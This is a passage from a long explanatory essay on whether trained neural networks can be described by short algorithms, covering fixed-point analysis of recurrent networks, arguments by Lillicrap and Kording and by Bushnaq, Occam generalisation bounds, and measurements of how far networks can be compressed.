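Smolensky aimed to formulate this hypothesis rather than argue for it. Unlike van Gelder's view, it allows algorithms as approximations. It also differs from the case of an ordinary computer, where the program predicts the results exactly and we can ignore the circuits. If Smolensky is right, we can predict a network's behavior exactly only by going back to its units.

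### Fixed points and the directions around them

Researchers have a standard method for finding the dynamics of a trained recurrent network. Write $x$ for the list of all the network's internal values and $F$ for the rule that turns them into the next list. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged:

$$x=F(x)$$

A network with one unit can show how this works. Its rule is $x_{t+1}=\tanh(2x_t)$, where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps every value between −1 and 1. Its three fixed points are 0 and roughly ±0.96.

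The next step is to linearise the rule by replacing it near each fixed point with a straight-line approximation. At 0 the slope is 2, so a small displacement doubles at every step and the state moves away. At ±0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so a small displacement shrinks to about a sixth of its size at every step and the state returns. The network therefore stores one bit, the sign of $x$. An input added inside the tanh must exceed about 1.9 to flip the bit from minus to plus. An input of 1 moves the state only to −0.72, and it then returns to −0.96.

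In a network with many units, the slope becomes a matrix, the Jacobian $J$. A small displacement $\delta$ from a fixed point becomes approximately $J\delta$ one step later. The eigenvectors of $J$ are the directions it stretches or shrinks without turning. A direction is stable if displacements along it shrink and unstable if they grow. An attractor is stable in every direction, while a saddle is stable in some and unstable in others.

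Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, worked out how to find these points in large networks. Running a network forwards leads to attractors but not to saddles, because the state drifts away from a saddle. Their networks change continuously, so $F(x)$ gives the speed and direction of change, and a fixed point is a state where $F(x)=0$. They minimise

$$q(x)=\tfrac12|F(x)|^2$$

which is zero at fixed points of every kind. They start the search many times from states that the network visits while it performs its task. The search can also stop at slow points, where the state changes so little that the linear approximation is still useful.

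Each linear approximation is accurate only near the state around which it is made. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, recommend covering the space of states with several such approximations and working out when the network passes from one to another. They also show a simple oscillator with three fixed points, where none of the three approximations describes the wider swings well.

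### A network that remembers three bits

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each input is usually zero but occasionally sends a brief pulse of +1 or −1. Each output has to hold the sign of the latest pulse from its matching input and ignore the other two inputs. The network therefore needs to remember three bits, which have eight possible combinations.

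The search started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each combination of bits. Another 16 are saddles with a single unstable direction. The remaining two have four unstable directions each and no obvious function.

The saddles lie between the memories. A state that starts near a saddle slides into one memory or another, depending on which side of the saddle it starts on. To check that the network uses the saddles, Sussillo and Barak gradually increased, from 0 to 1, the size of the pulse that switches the network from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1). Larger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle, until it crossed over and settled in the new memory.

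Nobody designed this arrangement, and training changed only the weights that produce the three outputs, which the network feeds back into itself. The other connections kept their random starting values. The motion these random weights help to produce can be described briefly as eight resting places with a threshold between neighbours, even though the weights themselves have no short description.

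Another network, with 200 units, receives an input specifying one of 51 frequencies and has to output a sine wave at that frequency. For each frequency, the network's state travels around a loop with a fixed point in the middle. The linear approximation at that point has two unstable directions, which together make the state rotate at a rate that closely matches the required frequency. This explains well how the network produces its waves, without using anything that resembles a list of instructions.

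Attractors also appear in brains. Vyas and colleagues describe an experiment by Inagaki and colleagues on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in a region that plans movements settled towards one of two fixed points, one for each direction. When the researchers disturbed the activity with light, it usually returned, but sometimes it moved to the other fixed point, and the mouse then made the wrong movement.

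### Choosing between motion and colour

The best-known use of the method is *Context-Dependent Computation by Recurrent Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013). Two monkeys watched moving coloured dots. A cue told them whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour while ignoring the other.

Recordings from the prefrontal cortex contained information about the irrelevant property. This does not fit the obvious algorithm, which would first block the irrelevant property and then add up the evidence about the relevant one. The researchers then trained a recurrent network on the same task and examined its fixed points. In each context, the network had a line of approximate fixed points leading from one choice to the other. Relevant evidence moved the network's state permanently along the line, while irrelevant evidence pushed the state off the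 line, after which it returned to where it had been.

We can reproduce the effect with three numbers: the position $y$ on the line, the push $p$ from motion, and the push $q$ from colour. When the task is to judge motion, let the rule be

$$y_{t+1}=y_t+0.5\,p_t,\qquad p_{t+1}=0.5\,p_t,\qquad q_{t+1}=0.5\,q_t$$

If $p$ starts at 1, $y$ rises by 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and ends up 1 higher. If $q$ starts at 1, it fades without affecting $y$. When the task is to judge colour, the first equation uses $q$ instead of $p$. Both pushes are present in both contexts, and the context determines which one has a lasting effect on $y$.

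"Add up the relevant evidence and choose by the total" is still a correct description of what this network does, and the variable $y$ holds the total. The dynamics rule out the more detailed algorithm that filters the evidence in a separate step first, because the network selects and adds up the evidence in a single process.

### Finite-state machines and integrators

The three-bit memory is easy to rewrite as an algorithm. Its states are the eight combinations of bits, and its only instruction is "when a pulse arrives, set the matching bit to the sign of the pulse". This is a finite-state machine, a system with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each input. The memory meets Brette's requirements because its attractors correspond to values of variables and the paths between them correspond to operations.

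As is normal for an algorithmic description, the machine leaves out some of what the dynamics explain, including how large a pulse has to be and how long a switch takes. The two kinds of explanation are therefore compatible for the three-bit memory, and the fixed points show how the network implements the algorithm.

Continuous dynamics can also be designed to carry out discrete computations. *Network attractors and nonlinear dynamics of neural computation* (Ashwin, Fadera and Postlethwaite, 2024) reviews systems in which stable states are joined by paths that the system takes only when an input exceeds a threshold. Researchers can choose the weights of a continuous-time network so that it moves through any finite diagram of states, and they have built a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, in the same way. Ashwin and colleagues describe these systems as something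 of a hybrid between discrete computation and continuous dynamics. They expect the states of real neural systems to be much more complex than those in the examples studied so far.

An integrator, which keeps a running total of its inputs, is a harder case. In an ideal integrator, every possible total is a fixed point, so the fixed points form a continuous line. A finite-state machine has to round the total. Suppose it has 101 states, for totals from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and receives the input 0.004 a hundred times. Each input is too small to move it to the next state, so its total stays at 0 when it should be 0.4. With more states it could register smaller inputs, but no finite number of states can represent every total.

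Whether this makes the integrator non-algorithmic depends on the definition of an algorithm. "Add the input to the total" is a valid instruction if an algorithm may store real numbers, which the definitions of Gurevich and Seiller both allow. But both require change to happen in steps. A network that updates in discrete steps can therefore follow an algorithm for adding up its inputs, while an integrator in continuous time, like the Watt governor, has no next step for an instruction to describe.

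On an actual computer the total has limited precision, so even this network has a finite number of states. But with 100 units and 16 bits each, there are $2^{1600}$ of them, and a table that size explains nothing. Treating the total as continuous lets us describe the network far more briefly, as adding up its inputs.

Trained networks are rarely perfect integrators. Vyas and colleagues point out that perfect integration needs fine tuning. If the total shrinks by 1% at each step, only 37% is left after 100 steps. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses, which requires remembering two continuous values. The network had a surface of slow points with only two true fixed points, rather than the plane of fixed points that a designer might build in. Over the 30 seconds or so of a normal trial, the state hardly drifts, so the surface works as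 a continuous memory. If left alone for 1,000 seconds, the state moves noticeably along the surface. The continuous description is therefore also an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how long the network has to remember.

### Whether networks share their dynamics

A dynamical explanation of one network applies to others trained on the same task only if they share its dynamics. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained thousands of recurrent networks of several types on three tasks, including remembering bits and choosing between two sources of evidence. The geometry of the networks' internal states varied a lot between types, but the arrangement of fixed points and the transitions between them were often the same.

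Later work found more variety. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared 3,400 networks on four tasks. More complex tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike. Larger networks were more alike in both respects. The greater similarity in dynamics on complex tasks fits the finding by Méloux and colleagues that richer tasks leave fewer competing explanations. Because the weights became less alike on the same tasks, comparing weights seems a poor way to find what networks have in common.

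Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2025) returned to context-dependent decisions in *Individual Variability of Neural Computations Underlying Flexible Decisions*. They showed mathematically that, under assumptions that fit the animal data, a network can select the relevant evidence in three ways, and every network that performs the task uses some combination of them. In the three-number example, context can change how strongly $p$ feeds into $y$, how far motion evidence pushes $p$, or how far that evidence pushes $y$ directly. The monkey recordings were compatible with any combination. Many rats trained on a similar task performed it about equally well but used different combinations.

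So the answer depends on how much detail the explanation includes. All of these solutions add up the relevant evidence, and a description at that level applies across networks and animals. Exactly how context selects the evidence may need a separate explanation for each one. Even the general method can differ between networks, as it did in the XOR experiment by Jarvis and colleagues.

### Networks without recurrence

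Fixed-point analysis relies on applying the same rule repeatedly. In an ordinary layered network, each layer has its own weights and runs once. The six-weight network turns two numbers into two others and then into one, so "a state that the rule leaves unchanged" has no meaning for it. We can still linearise such a network around an input. Near (3, 5), raising $a$ by a small amount lowers the output by the same amount, and near (5, 3) it raises the output by that amount. The linearisation describes how the network responds to small changes, but it doesn't reveal any memories or thresholds between them.

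Transformers are an intermediate case. Each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers, so we can treat the layers as moments in time and follow how the list changes. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) did this with a language model in *Transformer Dynamics* and found that in the lower layers the list changes in a way that resembles motion around an attractor. But every layer has different weights, so a fixed point of one layer, a state it leaves unchanged, may be changed by the next.

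A language model also has a loop outside its layers, because each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next. Each step of the loop picks a discrete token and adds it to the input, so the state grows, whereas the state in Sussillo and Barak's networks has a fixed size.

The method applies more directly to networks that reuse a layer. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019) describes networks whose result is a fixed point of one layer, so they are designed to satisfy $x=F(x)$. But even for recurrent networks, Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would help with tasks that involve many more dimensions.

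## Arguments that a trained network has no short description, and the replies

An algorithm and a map of fixed points are both far shorter than the list of weights they explain. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that a network trained on a complicated task probably has no short description of any kind. People can write the code for a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines. After training, the network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who can explain how it recognises a cat except by pointing to the weights and operations. Their argument runs as follows:

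1. People meaningfully understand a system only if they can describe it compactly.
2. A system that performs well in a complicated world needs a lot of information about that world.
3. Most of that information doesn't compress.
4. So no compact description of the system could do what the system does.
5. The rules by which the system learned are compact, so people can hope to understand those instead.

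They claim only that the first premise has been true so far. They say success would be an intermediate language in which people could write a strong Go player or image recogniser without training it.

### Tic-tac-toe and Go

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Lillicrap and Kording know of no such rules for Go. They estimate that Go has about $10^{1600}$ reasonably likely games (800 moves with 100 options each), so a rule that eliminates half of them still leaves $5\times10^{1599}$. They also expect the useful rules to have a long tail, so a player who had learned any small number of them could still improve a lot by learning the rest. Writers of Go books have long tried to reduce good play to instructions, largely without success.

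The number of games is weak evidence, because some games with huge numbers of positions have short strategies. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To win, you write the heap sizes in binary, one above another, and leave an even number of ones in every column whenever you can. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number of ones, so you take two counters from the heap of 3. The same rule works for a thousand heaps of a million counters. The failure of the Go books is better evidence, though it shows only that people haven't found short rules for playing well.

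Go even has a short strategy for perfect play, which is to follow every line of play to the end and choose a move that guarantees the best result. No computer could finish that search, so the claim about Go can only apply to descriptions that are fast enough to use.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make a related point about AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, so a short program could in principle regenerate AlphaZero's weights. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights (the length of the shortest program that outputs them) is therefore low. Finzi and colleagues think it would be wrong to conclude that AlphaZero has learned almost nothing, and they propose counting only programs that run within a time limit.

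If a description must run within a time limit, a Go network may have none much shorter than itself, but nobody has proved this. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that some data contain structure that fast programs need more bits to describe as the data grow, though the number of bits they can guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the data's size. For Go, the third premise is false as stated, because a short program can generate all the information. It may still be true of descriptions fast enough to play a game.

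### Facts about the world

The third premise is more convincing for recognising objects and using language. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No general principle predicts these facts. People can recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of objects, so even 1,000 bytes of knowledge about each kind would come to 30 million bytes. Some of that would compress, since any bird probably has feathers and lays eggs, but names, dates and historical accidents mostly wouldn't.

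Learning theory supports the second premise. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that the main obstacle to accurate prediction is often a long tail of rare cases, each with too few examples to reveal a pattern. A learner may have to memorise such cases to predict nearly as accurately as possible.

In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) constructed tasks in which any learner that comes close to the best possible accuracy must store nearly everything about a large share of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

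For example, suppose each object has 1,000 yes-or-no properties. Ten of them are the same for every member of a category, and the rest vary at random. A learner that has seen one member can't tell which ten matter, so it has to store nearly all 1,000 values. Seeing a second member lets it drop about half of the irrelevant properties. After a dozen members hardly any irrelevant properties remain, and the learner can store the category in about 110 bits, using ten bits to name each of the ten properties and one bit for its value.

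Brown and colleagues prove that, for some of their tasks, the learner must output a model exponentially larger than one that would be enough with more data. This weakens the step from the third premise to the fourth. A network may have no short description because it contains a lot of irrelevant detail, even though a much shorter program could do the same job equally well.

### The comparison with a gas

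Physicists can predict a gas's behaviour from its temperature and pressure, even though they can't list the state of every atom. Some neuroscientists expect brains to have a similar mid-level description, and one might hope for the same in artificial networks.

Lillicrap and Kording reject the comparison with a gas for two reasons. First, a few averages capture what matters about a gas because its atoms are identical and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas a brain cell may be unlike any other, and its connections may depend on experiences going back to birth. Second, a mid-level model that worked in a complicated world would have to contain the information about that world, so it couldn't be compact.

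The first reason rules out describing a network by averages, but not by an algorithm. A laptop's transistors have different roles, and their states may depend on a file saved years ago, yet its software is a far shorter description than a record of every transistor. The second reason repeats the main argument, so it adds no independent support. Lillicrap and Kording accept that people can build good models where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps our eyes steady when we move our heads.

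### Counting short programs

In *Mathematical Informatics*, Seiller gives a counting argument that doesn't depend on facts about the world. In this argument, a program of size $n$ has a succinct algorithm if it implements one of size $f(n)$ or less, where $f$ is a function that grows more slowly than its input, such as the square root. The proportion of programs that have a succinct algorithm approaches zero as programs get longer.

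There are $2^{1000}$ programs that are 1,000 bits long. The number of descriptions of 500 bits or less is

$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{500}=2^{501}-1$$

If each description specifies at most one program, the proportion of 1,000-bit programs with a description of 500 bits or fewer is less than $2^{501}/2^{1000}$, or one in $2^{499}$ (about one in $10^{150}$). Finzi and colleagues give the general rule that fewer than one in $2^c$ strings can be compressed by $c$ bits, so fewer than one in a million can be compressed by even 20 bits.

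Seiller concludes that we shouldn't expect generic settings of a network's weights to have succinct algorithms, but treats the question as open for trained networks. Trained networks aren't generic, because gradient descent selects weights that perform well. The counting argument doesn't show how far training departs from random weights. Similarly, almost all strings of letters are gibberish, but we can't infer much from this about the books in a library. If someone finds a short description of a trained network, the counting argument even supports the other side, because a description 100 bits shorter than the list of weights is very unlikely to exist by chance.

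Another limit of the counting argument is that it requires each description to determine the program bit for bit. Seiller meets this requirement by assuming a fixed procedure for turning algorithms into programs. But an algorithmic description is supposed to leave out numerical details, so many networks can share one.

If the last 100 bits of a 1,000-bit network are its output weights and all of them are zero, the network outputs 0 whatever the other 900 bits are. So $2^{900}$ networks share the description "output 0", far more than the $2^{501}$ programs that all the short descriptions could specify. These networks are still only one in $2^{100}$ of the total, but the example shows that networks with short algorithmic descriptions can be much more common than the count suggests, and how common they are depends on the architecture.

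### Generalisation as evidence of a short description

Lucius Bushnaq, who researches the inner workings of neural networks, argued that trained networks do have a short description in a 2023 debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. Networks often have more weights than training examples, so they could fit those examples in countless ways, most of which would fail on new ones. Yet trained networks often do well on new examples. Bushnaq says that, by well-established Bayesian mathematics, what such a network computes must have a description shorter than its training data, and therefore shorter than its weights.

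Bushnaq compares GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion weights, with a polynomial that has as many coefficients. Fitted to internet text, the polynomial would predict new text terribly, because it would be little more than a lookup table. GPT-3 predicts new text well, so Bushnaq infers that it contains something shorter than a lookup table. GPT-3 isn't an ideal example, because it trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is more than its number of weights, but the argument does fit many image-recognition networks, which have more weights than training examples.

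Bushnaq also explains how a network can be simpler than its number of weights suggests. Many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function, as with the networks that output 0, whereas each list of coefficients gives a different polynomial. The "effective" number of weights can therefore be much smaller than the actual number.

Even if a trained network has a short description, that description may not look like an algorithm that someone could run step by step. Bushnaq calls the belief that it does an "additional leap of faith". Segerie replied that nothing in the argument implies that humans could understand the description. A commenter added that even if the effective number of weights fell from a trillion to 100 million, there would still be far too many for a person to comprehend.

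### The Occam bound

The mathematical link between short descriptions and generalisation is often called an Occam bound, after the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Suppose we choose a language for describing predictors before we see any data, and then draw $m$ training examples independently from the same source as future examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor with a description of $L$ bits satisfies

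$$\text{true error}-\text{training error}\le\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Wilson (2025) states a more general version in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* and uses it to argue that the success of very large networks needs no new theory.

Like Seiller's argument, the proof relies on there being few short descriptions. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the main steps for predictors that make no training errors. If no description is the beginning of another, at most $2^k$ predictors have descriptions of $k$ bits or fewer. A predictor that is wrong 20% of the time gets 100 examples right with probability $0.8^{100}$, or about one in 5 billion. About a million predictors have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, so the chance that any of them is wrong that often and still gets all 100 examples right is below about one in 4,700. With 40 bits,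 there are about a trillion candidates, and the calculation no longer guarantees anything.

Now let $L$ be 100,000 bits, $m$ a million examples and $\delta$ 0.01. Then $L\ln 2$ is about 69,315 and $\ln 100$ is about 4.6, so the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{69{,}319}{2{,}000{,}000}}\approx 0.186$$

If the predictor is wrong on 2% of its training examples, we can be 99% confident that it is wrong on at most 20.6% of new ones. A description of 10,000 bits would reduce the maximum gap between these two error rates from 18.6 to 5.9 percentage points. Above about 2.9 million bits, the bound is useless because it exceeds 1, and an error rate is never higher than 1.

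A network with 10 million weights takes 160 million bits at 16 bits per weight. The bound is therefore uninformative for this network unless someone finds a much shorter description. Wilson suggests compressing the file that stores the network and using the compressed size.

### Why generalisation doesn't prove simplicity

The bound shows that predictors with short descriptions generalise. Bushnaq's argument relies on the converse, that predictors which generalise have short descriptions, which doesn't follow from the bound. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) that a learner can generalise well without any guarantee that it will.

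Nearest-neighbour prediction is a counterexample. Suppose you want to use a mango's colour and softness to predict whether it is good. You keep a record of every mango you have tried, and give a new mango the label of the most similar one in your records. This method makes no errors on its own records, because each mango is most similar to itself.

Nearest-neighbour prediction can also do well on new mangoes. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) cites a classic result that, as the number of records grows, the method's error rate approaches no more than twice the lowest possible rate. If 5% of mangoes differ unpredictably from others of the same colour and softness, no method can have an error rate below 5%. The error rate of nearest-neighbour prediction approaches 9.5%, the chance that either the new mango or its nearest neighbour, but not both, is an exception.

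The method stores three numbers for each mango, so it has more numbers than examples, yet it generalises. But its description includes all of its data. Its success depends on similar mangoes usually having similar labels, and the proof doesn't limit the length of any description.

Bushnaq could reply that nearest-neighbour prediction often comes close to a short rule. If a mango is good whenever its colour and softness scores add up to more than 1, predicting from the nearest recorded mango will give the same answer as that rule except near the boundary. But this is because mangoes are simple in this example. When a network generalises, this shows that it predicts new cases correctly. Whether a short description could also do so depends on how complicated the world is, which is what Lillicrap and Kording's premises are about.

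A tight Occam bound doesn't always indicate simplicity in the ordinary sense. Suppose someone fills 1,024 enormous tables with predictions by tossing coins, numbers the tables, and builds them into the language before seeing any data. Each table then has a 10-bit name. If one of them happened to fit a million examples, the bound would guarantee a gap of at most 0.24 percentage points because there were so few candidates, even though the table is pure noise.

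Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point more generally. Classical theorems relate generalisation to the size and flexibility of a set of predictors, and a set can be small even if every predictor in it is complicated. They know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an individual predictor, and they think the word "simplicity" makes this gap easy to miss. In their view, someone who says that networks generalise because they are biased towards simple solutions still has to explain why solutions that are simple in the chosen description language suit the data.

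Bushnaq's later essay, *From SLT to AIT* (2025), measures a behaviour's simplicity by how common it is among all possible settings of the weights. In the 1,000-bit example, at least one in every $2^{100}$ settings outputs 0, so specifying that behaviour takes at most 100 bits. The essay considers an idealised learner that averages over all settings, giving more influence to those that predicted earlier examples well. If some setting predicts well, the learner's total error exceeds that setting's error by at most the number of bits needed to specify its behaviour, plus an allowance for imprecision. This bound holds even if the new examples come from a different source.

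This is a better measure for networks than the number of weights, but the theorem still shows that simplicity leads to generalisation, not the converse. It also concerns the idealised learner instead of gradient descent. The essay conjectures, but doesn't prove, a version of the claim that behaviours which are common among a network's settings are also easy for ordinary short programs to learn.

### A short procedure and a long table

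A phone book with 10,000 random seven-digit numbers has no short description, since each number takes about 23 bits, or about 230,000 in total. But "find the name and read the number next to it" fully explains how to use it. Much of Bushnaq's disagreement with Lillicrap and Kording may come from the difference between a short procedure and the long table it uses.

Bushnaq expects GPT-3 to contain lookup tables, for instance to store the name of an actor's mother, and regards them as relatively easy to understand because they work like a database. The hard part is understanding what determines when and where the model looks something up.

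We can measure the two parts with a two-part code, which adds the length of a rule to the length of whatever the rule leaves unexplained:

$$\text{total length}=L(H)-\log_2 P(x\mid H)$$

Here $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule $H$, and $P(x\mid H)$ is the probability the rule gives the data $x$. The better the rule predicts the data, the smaller the second part. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this formula the most direct form of the minimum description length principle, which favours the explanation with the shortest total length.

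For example, it takes 1,000 bits to list whether each of 1,000 mangoes is good. Suppose a 100-bit rule is right about all but 20 of them. We can identify each exception with 10 bits, for a total of 300. A more elaborate rule takes 300 bits and has only five exceptions, for a total of 350, so the simpler rule gives a shorter description overall. We can score an algorithm that only approximately matches a network in the same way, by adding the bits needed to correct its errors to the length of the algorithm.

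What belongs in the rule depends on what we are describing. If we are describing a body of text, facts that recur belong in the rule, because storing them once makes the description shorter. To separate a network's procedure from its table, we have to describe the network itself. Finzi and colleagues discuss a measure that does roughly this, called sophistication, which is the length of the shortest description of a set in which the object is a typical member. The phone book has low sophistication despite its length, because it is a typical member of the set of all phone books of its size, and that set takes one line to describe.

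If a network resembles a phone book, Lillicrap and Kording are right that it has no short description, but wrong that this prevents people from understanding it. Their premise that understanding requires a short description is plausible for the procedure that looks up entries, but much less so for the entries themselves.

However, some long descriptions don't divide neatly into a procedure and a table. A tax code, for example, may have thousands of rules whose exceptions refer to other exceptions, so applying one rule requires checking many others. Go, as Lillicrap and Kording describe it, may be more like the tax code. Segerie suggested during the debate that chess programs might also contain memorised endgame strategies that have no short description.

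Interventions can help to distinguish a table of facts from a long procedure. Changing one number in a phone book leaves every other answer the same. If researchers can change one stored fact in a network without affecting unrelated answers, it makes sense to treat the facts as a table. If every change has effects throughout the network, the network may have a long procedure instead, and Lillicrap and Kording's conclusion would stand.

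Their premise that competence in a complicated world requires a lot of information also holds up, and Bushnaq says nothing to contradict it. Bushnaq's premise that networks generalise despite having room to memorise is also true. It makes a shorter procedure plausible, because a plain lookup table gives no output for an input it doesn't contain, but it doesn't show how short the procedure is.

### The training recipe as a description

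For many networks, the training code plus the data is an obvious description that is shorter than the weights. Yang and colleagues imagine a sender and a receiver who share a set of pictures, the training code and the network's starting weights, but only the sender has the labels. If there are 50,000 pictures in ten categories, each label takes about 3.3 bits and all of them take about 166,000. Once the sender transmits the labels, the receiver can repeat the training and obtain exactly the same network, even if its weights take 160 million bits.

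The sender can often do better by sending the labels in batches. After each batch, the receiver trains a network on the labels so far and uses it to predict the next ones, so the sender needs few bits for labels that the network predicts well. Yang and colleagues subtract from the total the number of bits the labels would take if the receiver had the finished network from the start. They use the difference, called the regret, to bound the description length of the trained weights. On two standard collections of small images, the regret and the gap between training and test error had a correlation above 0.9. This is some evidence that networks with shorter descriptions tend to generalise better, at least among networks of this kind.

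But a description shorter than the weights exists whether or not the network generalises. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which standard image networks fitted randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. The same 166,000 bits would be enough to rebuild a network that had memorised 50,000 random labels. By the counting argument, such a network almost certainly has no description much shorter than that, because anyone with the pictures could use the description to recover the labels. Being shorter than the weights therefore does not distinguish an algorithm from a memorised table. The claim that matters is Bushnaq's stronger one, that the description is shorter than the training data.

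The training recipe for a large language model may not be short, since it includes the training text, which can take up far more space than the weights. Even a short recipe wouldn't be an algorithmic description of the trained network. A trained network doesn't repeat its training each time it classifies a picture, so the steps of the recipe don't correspond to anything that happens between input and output. We can't use them to predict the effect of changing a hidden neuron's value, except by rebuilding the network and making the change.

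Lillicrap and Kording also value the recipe because someone who knows the architecture, learning rule and training objective can adapt them to new problems, whereas someone who has only a trained image network can do little with it beyond its original task. They recommend that neuroscientists likewise study how the brain learns instead of how it works once it has learned. This advice is sensible for building or modifying a learning system, but less helpful for explaining a particular network, because the same code and data can produce different methods from different starting weights, as appears to have happened with Morrison's two networks for $2x+2$.

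## How far trained networks can be compressed

Lillicrap and Kording argue that a trained network has no short description, and Bushnaq argues that it has one, but neither side says how many bits the shortest description would take. Researchers have tried to measure this length, including descriptions that a person couldn't read. No program can compute this length, called the Kolmogorov complexity, for every file, so the measurements only give bounds on it.

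If a network still works after we compress it to a 4-gigabyte file, its behaviour can be described in at most 4 gigabytes. If we can recover a gigabyte of random data from a network, any description that preserves this ability must be at least about a gigabyte long.

### Removing weights and rounding them

Pruning sets the least useful weights to zero. It saves less space than the share of weights removed suggests, because the file must also record where the remaining weights are. Suppose we keep one in ten of a network's 16-bit weights. Their values take 1.6 bits per original weight and their positions take about 0.47 more, so the file shrinks to 13% of its original size instead of 10%. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) write in *Requential Coding* that pruning can often remove all but a small fraction of the weights, but that for large language models, rounding the weights gives better performance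 than pruning for the same number of bits.

Rounding, or quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight can take 16 values, instead of 65,536 at 16 bits. According to *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), the best 4-bit methods lose almost no accuracy on language models, but accuracy drops sharply below 4 bits when methods round each weight by itself. At 2 bits, some of these methods do little better than guessing. The paper's own method rounds each small group of weights to the nearest entry in a shared list, then fine-tunes the list. Its 2-bit model keeps 90% of the original's average accuracy on question answering.

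At such low precision, the choice of what to preserve starts to matter. Quantisation methods usually adjust the rounding using samples of ordinary text. *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026) added examples from the kinds of task that quantisation had harmed most, in six models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. For one 2-bit method, this raised average accuracy on ten tasks by 1.83 percentage points, with most of the gain on the kinds of task the examples came from. About 90% of the gain remained when the examples marked wrong answers as correct, so the adjustment probably protected abilities the models already had.

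### Training in a random subspace

We can also ask how many numbers training really has to choose. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) introduced a way to find out. Let $\theta_0$ be a network's $D$ random starting weights and $P$ a fixed random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns. Training then adjusts only the $d$ numbers in $z$:

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz$$

Every weight can still change, but together the weights can move in only $d$ independent directions. Researchers increase $d$ until the network performs nearly as well as it does after ordinary training, often 90% as well. The smallest $d$ that achieves this is called the intrinsic dimension. A computer can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$ from a short random seed, so anyone who knows the architecture can rebuild the network from $z$ and the seed. The combined size of $z$ and the seed is therefore an upper limit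 on how much information is needed to specify the network, given its architecture.

The method works because many settings of the weights solve the same task. Suppose a network has three weights and its solutions form a line in three-dimensional space. The intrinsic dimension is then 2, because a random plane will almost certainly cross that line but a random line will almost certainly miss it.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 finding that 200 numbers were enough to adapt RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights, to a new task at 90% of full performance. At 16 bits each, those numbers take up 400 bytes. But they describe only the change to a model that had already learned English, not its original 335 million weights. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) found that networks trained from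 scratch to solve physics equations needed only 10 numbers to match ordinary training. Each of those networks learns the solution to one equation, a much narrower job than predicting text.

A network can be compressed to fewer numbers than its intrinsic dimension. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that the measured dimension depends on the training method and on how much loss one tolerates. In its experiments, pruned networks whose remaining weights had been retrained often reached a low loss with fewer numbers than random subspaces needed.

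### Compressing the training run

By the Occam bound, a small enough compressed size also guarantees that a network will do nearly as well on new data as on its training data. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained the first informative guarantees of this kind for language models, including models with over 800 million weights. It compressed them by combining random subspaces with another restriction on the weight matrices. The compressed models produced ungrammatical text.

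*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts each token, rather than each document, as a training example. This gives so many more examples that ordinary quantisation compresses even a model with 70 billion weights enough to guarantee some generalization. At 2 bits per weight, that model takes 140 billion bits, or about one bit for every nine tokens in the 1.2-trillion-token dataset. The guarantee covers new continuations of passages in the training data, but not new passages.

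A network's quantised size grows with its number of weights, however little it has learned. At 4 bits per weight, a network with a billion weights would take 4 billion bits even if it had trained on only three sentences. Prequential coding, which Yang and colleagues used for picture labels, avoids this by describing the training run instead. For text, that description is long because it has to encode every unpredictable word, including those from which the network learns nothing.

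The regret estimates the network's share of that total, but it isn't a strict upper limit. Finzi and colleagues explain that it can be too low because it is the difference between two amounts that may both be larger than necessary. The proof by Yang and colleagues avoids this problem only for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, and language models trained on each text only once do not.

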